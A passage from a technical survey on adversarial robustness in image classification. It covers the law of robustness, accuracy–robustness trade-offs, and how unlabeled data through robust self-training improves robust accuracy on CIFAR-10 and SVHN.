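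$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The theorem assumes inputs of length about 1. A model with only $n$ parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt d$, so its output changes steeply somewhere. Reducing the constant to about 1 takes roughly $nd$ parameters.

The law has four conditions:

- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
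- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise, so even the best predictor makes some error on average.
- The model's training error is below this noise level, so it has fitted some of the noise.

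The proof idea starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. To fit the labels, the function must output $+1$ on about half of the inputs and $-1$ on the rest. At least one of these values differs from the function's mean by at least 1, and by isoperimetry the function outputs that value with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance of fitting all $n$ points is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants.

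A model class contains many functions, so one of them might still fit by luck. If each of the $p$ parameters has 1,000 distinguishable values, there are $1000^p$ functions, and the chance that any of them fits is at most $1000^p e^{-nd/L^2}$. This bound is tiny unless $6.9\,p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and solving that condition for $L$ gives the law.

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the bound is nearly the best possible. A function can fit the training set with a smooth bump at each training point, as high as that point's label. This function needs $n(d+1)$ numbers to store the points and labels, and its Lipschitz constant is about 1. But it outputs zero on almost every new input, so a smooth fit to the training set doesn't guarantee accuracy on test images.

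### Reading the law for real datasets

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Since handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law's estimate was closer to these results than the classical rule of one parameter per training example, but Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison "highly speculative".

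By one estimate, a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. The estimate is based on 14 million images. Most researchers use the 1,000-class version, which has about 1.3 million images and would lower the estimate about tenfold.

The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 154 million parameters with all 3,072 dimensions and 1 million with an effective dimension of 20. A WRN-28-10 has about 36 million, which is between the two estimates, so we cannot tell from the law whether such a network is too small.

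The dependence on $d$ also comes from isoperimetry. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, allowed inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The original rate still holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. A model with $nd$ parameters exceeds that limit whenever $d$ is above 61. Past the limit, the proven minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit falls to about $n\sqrt d$, which is 1.7 million for MNIST at its full dimension. Peter also cites a bound by Wu, Huang and Zhang that needs no concentration assumption and has no factor of $d$.

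Other work has extended the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks, though the limit is necessary for three layers. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derived a requirement of order $nd$ for classifiers, and *Does Order Matter* cites an extension by Das and colleagues to common classification losses.

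The law does not directly limit robust accuracy, because it concerns training error and Euclidean distance, whereas the standard benchmark measures test error under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A network can also avoid the law if training stops before it fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke saw Rice and colleagues' results on early stopping as confirmation. Having enough parameters does not always make a model robust, either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models that remain sensitive to perturbations however many parameters they have.

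### Network size and robust test accuracy

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied test error directly, for two classes separated by a fixed distance and networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. About $nd$ parameters are enough to robustly classify $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions. But for some pairs of classes, the number of parameters needed to robustly classify new points grows exponentially with $d$, even when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly without an attack.

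Their construction resembles Prach and Lampert's example, in which one tiny entry reveals the label but an attacker can erase that entry. Here the other $d-1$ entries lie on a grid with $K$ values per entry, and each grid point has an arbitrary label. A robust network must therefore reproduce the labels of most of the $K^{d-1}$ grid points.

The proof uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A network architecture that can reach 90% robust accuracy for every labelling of the grid needs a VC dimension of at least $0.05\,K^{d-1}$. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with their number of parameters, so that number must grow exponentially with $d$. With $K=4$ and $d=3{,}072$, the number of grid points has 1,849 digits.

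This worst-case result requires labels with no pattern across the grid, whereas similar photographs usually show similar objects. If the data lie on a surface with $k$ dimensions, the required size is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$, and Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 dimensions for MNIST. They conjectured that limited expressive power causes the low robust test accuracy of real networks. Prach and Lampert concluded instead that capacity is not the current bottleneck on CIFAR-10, because their networks could fit its training images robustly. Larger networks score higher in experiments, but these bounds do not predict by how much.

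### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution for which no amount of data can give both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Each input has a label $y=\pm1$, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The strong feature equals $y$ with probability 95% and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

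Take $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt d = 0.03$:

- The average of the weak features has mean $0.03\,y$ and standard deviation 0.01. Its sign gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time.
- An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ moves that mean to $-0.03\,y$. The same classifier is now correct only about 0.1% of the time.
- The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot flip a value of size 1.

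Combining the features more cleverly does not avoid the conflict, because Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\,\delta$. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and at 96% it is at most 76%.

The factor of 19 is the ratio of correct to incorrect strong features. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks the same as a clean input from the other class with an incorrect one, so the classifier must get one of them wrong. Gaining one point of clean accuracy can therefore lower robust accuracy by up to 19 points.

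In their image experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. With more images, the benefit shrank, and then adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

### Distances between image classes

In that example, the same input can come from either class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether image classes are similarly close together. For each image, they found the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

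| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack bound | Training distance divided by bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 SVHN training images.

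If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest member can be perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of size $r$. An image that moves by at most $r$ stays within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other class. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, or 27 out of 255 pixel levels, more than three times the usual bound of 8. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

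Yang and colleagues' measurement is weaker evidence than it appears, because random points in high dimensions are nearly always far apart. In a sample of 50,000 points from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with $d=10{,}000$, even the closest two points from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature. That is about 70 times the attack bound, yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust on that distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their result applies to the images they measured and does not prove anything about the whole distribution. Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists, as Prach and Lampert argue, because people classify most photographs correctly and small perturbations do not change their answers.

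### Existence and learnability

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to find from a limited training set. Yang and colleagues' classifier requires the distance from an input to every possible image of each class. With a finite training set, the nearest equivalent is to give the input the same label as the closest training image.

Prach and Lampert calculated that if some classifier is robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\delta$, then $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ training examples are enough for copying the nearest label to give 99% robust accuracy at size $\delta/2$. For CIFAR-10 and $\delta/2 = 8/255$, that number has about 3,700 digits. Better methods need far fewer examples, but the existence of a robust classifier does not by itself guarantee that one can be learned from a realistic number of examples.

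The two sides of the dispute are therefore compatible. Tsipras and colleagues themselves noted that a network may rely on fragile features even when a perfect robust classifier exists. Adversarial training stops the network from using those features, and clean accuracy falls if the network cannot learn robust ones to replace them.

Results from trained networks fit this account. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 93.8% clean test accuracy and 0% under a ten-step PGD attack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 83.5% and raised accuracy under attack to 43.5%, although accuracy on attacked training images was about 93%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to TRADES with $\beta=3$ raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4% and accuracy under attack from 46.6% to 49.0%. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the record-holding models have improved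 in both clean and robust accuracy since 2018. These joint gains mean that the earlier models had not yet reached the limit set by any intrinsic trade-off.

In practice, adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images, where the most robust network scores almost six points below the best ordinary one. Researchers do not know how much of that loss would remain with unlimited data. Nakkiran, cited in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), attributed the loss to models that are too simple, which would make it a problem of network size.

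### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the images that a network assigns to a class with the images that people would. They defined a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels to raise the class probability until it passed 90%.

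They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal components:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the ratio is 10. The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

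An ordinary WRN-28-10 had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. Salvatore and colleagues called the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They found similar mismatches in an ImageNet network and in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. In CLIP, the dimension was about the same for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

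Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, many of them adversarially trained, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimension, measured by participation ratio. The most robust network had a ratio of about 250, still around 25 times that of photographs. One network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, depending on the class, and its samples looked like noise. A network with 71% robust accuracy had its lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, for horses, dogs and deer, and its samples from those classes were recognisable.

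Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a region that fills most of image space is close to every image. In their simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. But a perturbation of 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of at most 3, so the model cannot by itself explain attacks this small.

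The sampling method could also produce much of the correlation. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the samples are still almost pure noise, so a high ratio partly reflects how easily the network changes its answer. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, since they typically assign 60% to 70% probability to photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. Training a network to have a lower-dimensional manifold would test whether dimension is a cause, but none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

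## How unlabeled data can replace labeled data

Photographs are easy to collect from the web, but people have to sort them into classes. If robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification, the amount of extra work depends on whether the additional examples need labels. In 2019, four groups independently developed ways to use unlabeled examples instead of labeled ones.

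### A stability term without labels

A classifier $f$ gets an attacked image wrong only if it was already wrong on the clean image, or if its answer changes somewhere in the norm ball. Averaged over all images, this gives

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; P\big(f(x)\ne y\big) + P\big(f(x')\ne f(x)\text{ for some }x'\text{ in the ball}\big)$$

The first term is the clean error. The second, the stability term, can be computed without labels, like the penalty in TRADES. It is slightly larger than the boundary error because it also counts images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack and classifies differently under attack.

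Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that the stability term is the larger of the two on CIFAR-10, even for adversarially trained networks.

Some labels are still necessary, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable but useless. But ordinary training on the available labels already produces classifiers that are accurate, though fragile.

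*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) turned the inequality into a learning bound. The labeled examples have to control only the clean error, as in ordinary learning. But the stability term refers to the whole distribution of images, and the bound does not give the number of unlabeled images needed to make a network stable on new ones.

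### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label $\tilde y$ to every unlabeled image $\tilde x$.
3. Train a second network on both sets of images with a robust loss, by minimising

$$\sum_i L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + w\sum_j L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

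The first network only labels clean images, so it doesn't need to be robust, and adversarial training would make its labels less accurate. The robust loss in the third step is essential. When Carmon and colleagues used the ordinary loss in both stages, the final network had 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

Their robust loss is TRADES with $\beta = 6$. On CIFAR-10, they used a WRN-28-10 for both networks, and the first had 96.0% test accuracy. They combined the 50,000 labeled images with 500,000 unlabeled ones and drew half of every batch from each set. Each pseudo-labeled image therefore counts one tenth as much as a labeled image ($w=0.1$). The lower weight makes sense because pseudo-labels contain more errors and the unlabeled images may be less relevant.

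A second version of the method gives certified accuracy. It replaces the worst perturbation in the TRADES penalty with random Gaussian noise. At test time, the classifier adds noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that a clear majority guarantees that the prediction will stay the same under any $\ell_2$ perturbation up to a certain size.

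### Online and fixed targets

Uesato and colleagues called their approach unsupervised adversarial training and developed two forms of it. With *online targets*, the network's own current predictions on the clean image serve as the target for the perturbed one:

$$L_{\text{online}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current parameters that the gradient computation treats as constant. Without the constant copy, the networks learned to give every class the same probability on unlabeled images. These predictions are perfectly stable, but test accuracy stayed close to random.

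With *fixed targets*, an ordinary classifier trained on the labeled images assigns each pseudo-label $\hat y$ once, before adversarial training begins:

$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} -\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')$$

The combined method, UAT++, adds 5 times the online loss to the fixed loss. To save computation, it finds one perturbed image for the fixed loss and uses it in both terms.

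The fixed-target form differs from robust self-training only in the loss. Carmon and colleagues compare the pseudo-label with the prediction on the clean image and penalise any change in that prediction within the ball. Uesato and colleagues compare the pseudo-label with the prediction on the perturbed image. The table shows the losses for an unlabeled image in a two-class problem, where the network gives the pseudo-label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the worst perturbed one.

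| Method | Loss on an unlabeled image | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | $-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x) + 6\,\mathrm{KL}$ | 0.11 + 1.36 = 1.46 |
| Fixed targets | $-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')$ | 0.51 |
| Online targets | $5\,\mathrm{KL}$ | 1.13 |
| UAT++ | $-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x') + 5\,\mathrm{KL}$ | 0.51 + 1.13 = 1.64 |

A wrong pseudo-label would change every value except the one for online targets. Carmon and colleagues could not tell which robust loss works better, because the two papers also used different network sizes, batch sizes and unlabeled images, and their final accuracies were similar.

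Zhai and colleagues also let the targets change during training, but they treat the network's most likely class as the true label and apply the cross-entropy loss to the perturbed image. Their method is close to virtual adversarial training, an earlier technique for improving clean accuracy with unlabeled data. That technique perturbs images with a single attack step, which was too weak to make the network robust on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was about 2% or less with one step, while the seven-step version reached 34% with 5,000 labels and 42% with 10,000.

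Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, avoided committing to one label. Their attacker has a total budget for moving the whole training distribution, instead of a separate bound for each image. For every unlabeled image, they compute the adversarial loss $q_y$ under each possible class $y$ and combine the results:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} e^{\lambda q_y}\Big)$$

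where $K$ is the number of classes. If two classes have losses of 0.5 and 2.5, a very negative $\lambda$ gives the minimum, 0.5, which amounts to trusting the class that fits best. Setting $\lambda=-1$ gives about 1.07, and $\lambda$ near zero gives the average, 1.5. A positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to the class that fits worst, a pessimistic choice for cases where the model suits the data badly.

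### One label in the Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model allows an exact comparison between labeled and unlabeled examples. Carmon and colleagues applied self-training to this model. They averaged the labeled points to get a first classifier, used it to label the unlabeled points, and averaged those newly labeled points to get the final classifier.

They set the noise to $\sigma=(n_0d)^{1/4}$, so that $n_0$ labeled examples give a clean error of at most one third. If $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is larger than some constant, two routes lead to an expected robust error of at most 0.1%:

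- $4\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ labeled examples
- $n_0$ labeled examples and $288\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabeled ones

The two totals grow in the same way with $d$ and $\epsilon$, so, up to a constant factor, all the additional examples that robustness requires can be unlabeled.

The proof looks at what wrong pseudo-labels do to the average. Each point is $x_i = y_i\theta^* + z_i$, where $z_i$ is noise, so the average of $\tilde n$ pseudo-labeled points is

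$$\hat w_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i x_i = \gamma\,\theta^* + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i z_i$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. Wrong labels shorten the signal $\theta^*$ without turning it in another direction. Since a linear classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights, a shorter signal does no harm once enough points have averaged out the noise.

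The pseudo-labels depend on the noise in the points, which complicates the proof. But the first classifier uses only each point's component along one direction, so the noise in the other $d-1$ directions is independent of the pseudo-labels. The proof bounds the noise in that one direction separately.

The constants are loose. With a first-stage error of up to one third, the proof guarantees only that $\gamma$ is at least 1/6 with high probability. A signal one-sixth as long requires 36 times as many points, and a loose bound on the noise doubles that, which explains the factor of 72 between the constants 4 and 288.

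The earlier example, with $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=10$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, is the case $n_0=1$. One labeled example gave a clean error of 16% and a robust error of 84%. Now add 100 unlabeled points:

- The first classifier labels about 84% of them correctly, so $\gamma \approx 0.84-0.16 = 0.68$.
- Each weight in the new average is $\pm0.68$ plus noise with standard deviation 1. The mean margin is about $0.68\times10{,}000 = 6{,}800$.
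- The length of the weight vector is about $\sqrt{10{,}000\times(0.46+1)}\approx121$, so the margin has a standard deviation of about 1,210.
- The weights have an average size of about 0.98, so the attack lowers every margin by about $0.25\times9{,}800 = 2{,}450$.
- The robust error is about $\Phi(-4{,}350/1{,}210)$, or 0.02%.

These 100 pseudo-labeled points are about as useful as $0.68^2\times100\approx46$ correctly labeled ones. Ten pseudo-labeled points would give a robust error of about 45%, compared with 15% for ten correctly labeled ones. The theorem's formula gives 1,800 unlabeled points for this setting, because it allows for much worse pseudo-labels.

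Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result in which one label and $256\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabeled points are enough, but they assumed that $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$. At that noise level, the first classifier is over 99% accurate, and one labeled example is often enough for robustness without unlabeled data. The threshold derived earlier, $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, implies that at $\epsilon=0.25$ unlabeled points are needed only above about 650 million dimensions. Carmon and colleagues' theorem is more informative because it covers weak pseudo-labels.

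Zhai and colleagues used the unlabeled points first. The two classes lie on opposite sides of zero along $\theta^*$, so the points spread out most in that direction, and principal component analysis can find it without labels. One labeled point then shows which side belongs to class $+1$. In the example, a point lies about 100 from zero along $\theta^*$ with noise of 10, so a single label almost certainly identifies the sides correctly. Their theorem requires on the order of $d$ unlabeled points instead of $\sqrt d$ because of a condition in the proof, but it does not show that fewer points would fail.

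### When only some of the data is relevant

Unlabeled images from the web often show none of the classes in question. Carmon and colleagues modelled this by drawing only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabeled points from the two classes and the rest from noise centred at zero. The first classifier still labels the irrelevant points, which add noise to the average but no signal.

The signal shrinks from $\gamma\theta^*$ to $\alpha\gamma\theta^*$ while the noise stays the same, so self-training needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many points in total and $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant ones. If half of the 100 points in the example are irrelevant, the robust error rises from 0.02% to about 11%. Bringing it back to 0.02% takes about 400 points, 200 of them relevant. If only 10% of the points are relevant, it takes about 10,000.

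Carmon and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so their procedure does incur this penalty. This is a reason to filter out irrelevant images before training, provided the filter does not discard too many useful ones.

### How few labels are enough in general

Learning theorists study how many examples are enough for a whole class of models, whatever the distribution of the data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that any class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable from labeled examples. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. They also showed that a learner sometimes has to output a classifier from outside the class. For some classes, every learner restricted to the class has a robust error above one eighth with probability at least one seventh, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

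Attias, Hanneke and Mansour found in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (2022) that the number of labeled examples needed depends on a smaller quantity, $VC_{\mathcal U}$. This is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible labeling while keeping the label constant throughout the norm ball around each point. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1 and $\ell_2$ perturbations of size $r$, it is about $1/r^2$, regardless of the number of input dimensions. With $r=0.1$ and 3,072 dimensions, $VC_{\mathcal U}$ is about 100, while the ordinary VC dimension is 3,073.

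Their algorithm closely resembles robust self-training. It first learns a classifier from the labeled examples, counting as a mistake any input for which a candidate classifier's prediction changes within the ball around it. This classifier then labels the unlabeled examples, and a robust learner trains on the result.

Suppose some classifier in the class is perfectly robust and the target robust error is 3%. The first stage uses enough labels that at most 1% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. The perfect classifier then has a robust error of at most 1% when measured against the pseudo-labels, and the robust learner finds a classifier whose error is at most 1% higher, or 2%. Measuring against the true labels adds at most 1%, which brings the total to at most 3%.

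This algorithm needs a number of labels proportional to $VC_{\mathcal U}$, up to logarithmic factors, and about as many unlabeled examples as a fully supervised method would need labeled ones. For any $n$, there are classes for which supervised learning needs at least $n$ labels, while this algorithm needs only a constant number of labels and on the order of $n$ unlabeled examples. Ordinary learning has no such gap in this general setting. If the first stage trains an ordinary classifier, as in robust self-training, the number of labels grows with the VC dimension instead but is still far below the exponential bound.

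The result is much weaker when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. If the best one has a robust error of $\eta$, the algorithm guarantees only that its output has a robust error of at most about $3\eta$. The pseudo-labels can be wrong on a share $\eta$ of the inputs, so the best classifier may have an error of $2\eta$ measured against them, and switching back to the true labels can add another $\eta$. If $\eta$ were 26%, the robust error of the best CIFAR-10 network today, the guarantee would be about 78%, which is worse than the 50% error of guessing at random between two classes.

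More unlabeled data cannot fix this. Attias and colleagues proved that reaching an error close to $\eta$ can take as many labels as supervised learning is known to need, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. With a number of labels proportional to $VC_{\mathcal U}$, no algorithm can guarantee an error much less than $1.5\,\eta$ for every class. They left open where the best factor lies between 1.5 and 3.

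### Clean accuracy in linear regression

Unlabeled data can also prevent adversarial training from lowering clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) examined a toy regression problem in which a robust fit to a small training set has a higher clean error than an ordinary fit. The difference shrinks as the training set grows. An ordinary fit needs only a few labels to predict the rest well, so self-training can supply the missing examples. It removed most of the difference.

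*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* analyses robust self-training for linear regression in general. Let $\theta_{\text{std}}$ be an ordinary solution that fits the labeled examples exactly. Robust self-training looks for the $\theta$ whose predictions are closest to those of $\theta_{\text{std}}$, under two conditions. It must also fit the labeled examples exactly, and its predictions must not change under any allowed perturbation. The quantity it minimises is

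$$(\theta-\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{std}})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over all inputs, which unlabeled data can estimate. The expression equals the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions.

If the labels follow a true linear function $\theta^*$ without noise, and perturbations do not change that function, $\theta^*$ meets both conditions. The conditions are linear, so the closest solution $\theta_{\text{rst}}$ forms a right angle with $\theta_{\text{std}}$ and $\theta^*$. With distances measured in the same way, Pythagoras' theorem gives

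$$\|\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta^*\|^2 = \|\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta_{\text{rst}}\|^2 + \|\theta_{\text{rst}}-\theta^*\|^2$$

The left side is the clean error of the ordinary solution and the last term is the clean error of the robust solution, so the robust solution's clean error is no larger. The argument assumes enough unlabeled data to know $\Sigma$ exactly.

### Where the guarantees stop

Unlabeled data reduces the number of labels a robust classifier needs, but not the number of examples. In Prach and Lampert's example with 23 entries, a few labels are enough to pseudo-label every other input correctly. But a robust classifier has to learn 4.2 million combinations, and seeing 95% of them would still take about 12.6 million random inputs. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, even unlimited data, labeled or unlabeled, would not help.

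The Gaussian theorem also depends on wrong pseudo-labels only weakening the signal. An image classifier's mistakes can be systematic. If it labels most photographs of a certain kind of cat as dogs, the second network can learn to classify them robustly as dogs, and more unlabeled images of the same kind will reinforce the error. Uesato and colleagues say that training with fixed targets produces a smoothed version of the first classifier, which keeps that classifier's predictions on clean images.

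The general theory leaves out the hardest step for neural networks, which is finding a robust learner that is certain to succeed once it has enough examples. Attias and colleagues' algorithm relies on such a learner. Adversarial training has no such guarantee, so only experiments can show how much it gains from unlabeled photographs.

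## How much unlabeled images help, and which ones

Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. both tested their methods on CIFAR-10 with unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures gathered through keyword searches on image search engines and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Newer models have passed the accuracies they reported in 2019, but their experiments are still useful because they separately vary the number of images, the images' relevance and the quality of the labels.

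### Selecting 500,000 images

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, but most of the collection shows none of the ten classes, and the keywords are unreliable labels. Carmon and colleagues selected relevant images in three steps:

1. They trained a WRN-28-10 on eleven classes: the ten from CIFAR-10 and one made up of a million random images with keywords that do not occur in CIFAR-10. It could tell CIFAR-10 images from the others 93.8% of the time.
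2. They removed every image within a Euclidean distance of about 7.8 from a CIFAR-10 test image, so that near-copies of the test set could not enter the training set. About 66 million candidates remained.
3. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to it with the highest confidence.

They estimated that 90% to 95% of the selected images were relevant. Many of the supposed frogs and deer showed something else.

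Robust self-training on these images and the 50,000 labeled ones gave 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack with five restarts, which Carmon and colleagues had tuned against their own model. The published TRADES network, which was slightly larger and trained without extra images, had 84.9% clean accuracy and 55.4% robust accuracy under the same attack. When Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with the TRADES settings and early stopping, it reached 54.1% robust accuracy, so the unlabeled images added about eight points. An earlier method that first trained a network adversarially on labeled ImageNet photographs had reached 57.4%.

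AutoAttack later lowered the figure for the self-trained model to 59.5%, which is the 2019 record on the RobustBench leaderboard.

Carmon and colleagues saw robust overfitting only when they trained without the unlabeled images. However, their run with those images used each one only about ten times, and Rice and colleagues saw overfitting in longer runs.

The extra images also raised certified accuracy by 3 to 5 points across a range of $\ell_2$ bounds when training used random noise in place of the attack. The certificate also covers small $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.435. At that size, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, a gain that does not depend on the strength of any attack.

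### The value of labels

SVHN has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones. Since all the images have true labels, Carmon and colleagues could measure how much the labels help by removing them. They used an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4/255 on the attacks.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core set only | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| Core set and extra images without labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
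| Core set and extra images with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The unlabeled images added 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 for the labeled ones. Conditions were favourable because every extra image showed a house number and the first classifier mislabeled only 1.6% of them.

Uesato and colleagues used far fewer labels. On CIFAR-10 they kept the labels of 4,000 images and treated another 32,000 as unlabeled. On SVHN they used 1,000 labeled and 60,000 unlabeled images, with a smaller bound of 0.01. The attack took 20 gradient steps.

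| Training data | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | SVHN robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Labeled and unlabeled images | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Same images, all labeled | 55.5% | 86.2% |

Uesato and colleagues concluded that unlabeled images provide over 95% of the improvement that labeled ones do. The accuracies in the table give slightly lower shares, 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. Robust accuracy was 51.9% with 2,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

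Carmon and colleagues ran a similar test at a larger scale. They removed the labels from part of CIFAR-10 and added those images to their 500,000 unlabeled ones, so the total number of images stayed the same. With 8,000 labels, robust accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of the best network trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. With 2,000 labels, it was about two points lower. They expected better pseudo-labels to improve these results, since they had trained the first classifier on the labeled images alone.

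### Errors in the pseudo-labels

The first classifier makes more mistakes when it has fewer labels to train on. Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of these mistakes by training on 4,000 labeled and 16,000 pseudo-labeled CIFAR-10 images. They introduced errors either by replacing labels with random wrong ones or by training the first classifier on between 500 and 20,000 separate examples, which gave it error rates from 48% down to 7%.

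Label errors made by a classifier did somewhat more damage than random ones. With random errors, robust accuracy stayed roughly level until about 20% of the labels were wrong. When half were wrong, it had fallen by less than ten points and was still 8.0 points higher than without unlabeled images. With a classifier's errors, robust accuracy stayed roughly level at error rates between 7% and 23%, and at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than without unlabeled images.

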